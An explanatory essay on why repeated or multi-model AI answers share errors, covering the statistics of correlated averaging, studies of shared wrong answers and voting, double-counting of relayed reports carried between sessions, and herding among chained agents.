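Suppose a model estimates many different quantities, and its errors have a standard deviation of *s*. Part of each error recurs in every session because it comes from the weights or the question, and the rest changes from session to session. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two sessions. To find the variance of the average of *n* answers, we add up *n* variances, each equal to *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*², then divide by *n*²:

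variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If *s* is 10, *r* is 0.5 and *n* is 100, the variance is 100 × (0.5 + 0.005) = 50.5, and the standard deviation is about 7.1. With independent errors it would have been 1. In general, *n* correlated answers are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, so these hundred sessions are worth about two.

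Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the answers share. If the model's estimates are also 20 too high on average, the typical error (the square root of bias² + variance) falls only from 22.4 to 21.2.

### Mistakes that different models share

One way to reduce *r* is to ask different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this would help, using the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%.

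Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong answers that look right to everyone, and some could come from mistakes in the answer key. But models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing a weak model with a strong one may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing models.

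These percentages can't be used as *r* in the formula for averages, because they measure agreement on wrong answers rather than correlation. A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring *r*. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a person's rating from each model's. For typical models from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. If *r* is 0.65, averaging any number of models reduces the standard deviation by at most a fifth. The true correlation is probably lower, because an odd rating from the person would make all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

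Shared mistakes also weaken voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Even if each of the 15 models were right only 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, so the vote's low score is hard to explain by weaker models alone, without shared errors. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user would not have known which model to believe.

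*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong, so switching between those models would not have helped. Each question had nine wrong options, and on some of the 160, every model chose the same wrong one.

These results partly support Nikolaiev's suggestion that models may not differ much from one another. They also weaken the objection to relying on copies of one model, but only because a set of different models is less useful than it seems.

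A reviewer can share the author's mistakes too, and starting the review in a new session doesn't change that. Kim and colleagues found that a model that graded other models against its own answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

### How old answers get into new sessions

So far the new context has contained nothing from earlier sessions, but many products carry information over automatically. A chatbot may save notes about its user and load them into later conversations. If the chatbot that answered "seizure" saved a note that the user is treating a patient with seizures, the next session would start with that diagnosis in its context. System instructions can have the same effect if someone rewrites them after an earlier conversation. A shared file can too, if one programming agent uses it to record its theory of a bug for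 the next agent.

A user can check whether saved material is influencing the answers by asking the same question several times with it and several times without it.

A model can also mistake its own earlier answer for new evidence when that answer reappears in a new session. Suppose a finding in a patient's notes triples the odds of a seizure, from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The model mentions the finding in a summary, a colleague quotes the summary in an email, and the user pastes the notes, the summary and the email into a new session. If the model treats these as three independent findings, it will reach odds of 3³ = 27:1, or 96%, when the odds should still be 3:1 because the summary and the email only repeat what is in the notes.

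Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether two small models could avoid this double counting when the prompt stated where every report came from. Each case had a yes-or-no question, sources with known track records, and reports that either gave a new observation or passed on an old one. In one test, they added eight consecutive reports that only relayed earlier ones, each quoting the model's own previous probability.

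The models should not have changed their answers, but after ordinary training on such cases, their log-odds moved by 1.01 and 1.11 on average. A shift of 1.01 would turn 50% into 73%. When training also penalised a model for changing its answer in response to new reports that contained no new evidence, the shifts fell to 0.09 and 0.12, which would turn 50% into 52% or 53%.

A model could pass this test by ignoring every new report. To check for this, the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and content, one a relay and the other a new observation. With ordinary training, the first model, Qwen3-4B, distinguished between them only about 3% as much as it should have, compared with 78% with the new method.

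All the cases were artificial, and the prompts stated which reports were based on which others. Text that a user pastes into a chat often lacks that information. The method teaches a model to use a record of sources but doesn't supply one, so someone still has to record which statements came from the model.

A model may not discount a text enough even when the text is openly unreliable. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o science questions with different kinds of supporting text. Its accuracy was 73% with no text, 91.5% with a proper explanation, and 88% with an explanation that reached the answer by guesswork or vague memory. Its stated confidence fell only slightly, from 92.5% with no text to 90.2% with the guess. The guesses in this experiment were always right, so following them improved accuracy, but a wrong guess saved from an earlier session could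 look just the same.

### Herding among fresh agents

When many agents work together, one agent's output can become the next one's input. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues showed how this can make a whole group path-dependent. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents exchanged no messages, so the only information passed from one to the next was the running count of recommendations for each song.

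For each model and each way of listing the songs, the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents, all starting with counts of zero. The groups ended up with different favourites. When the songs were in random order, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did in 12 of the 13 models. When the most popular songs were at the top, this was true of all 13. In the human experiment, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was sorted by popularity.

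The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two groups. When the songs were in random order, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. When the list was sorted, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people, while models without reasoning were on average more than twice as unpredictable. Over time, people's choices also moved back towards the songs' independent appeal more than the models' did. The comparison with people is rough because the models read lyrics instead of listening to music.

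Following the counts can be rational, because earlier recommendations are some evidence that a song is good. But later agents had also seen the counts, so their recommendations partly repeated the earlier ones. An agent that treats 40 recommendations as 40 independent opinions therefore counts the first few many times over.

Hiding the counts prevented this. When agents could not see what the others had recommended, two groups of 720 from the same model gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. A user who wants several opinions can likewise collect every answer before showing any session another's. This makes the results more repeatable, but the sessions will still share any preferences in the model's weights.
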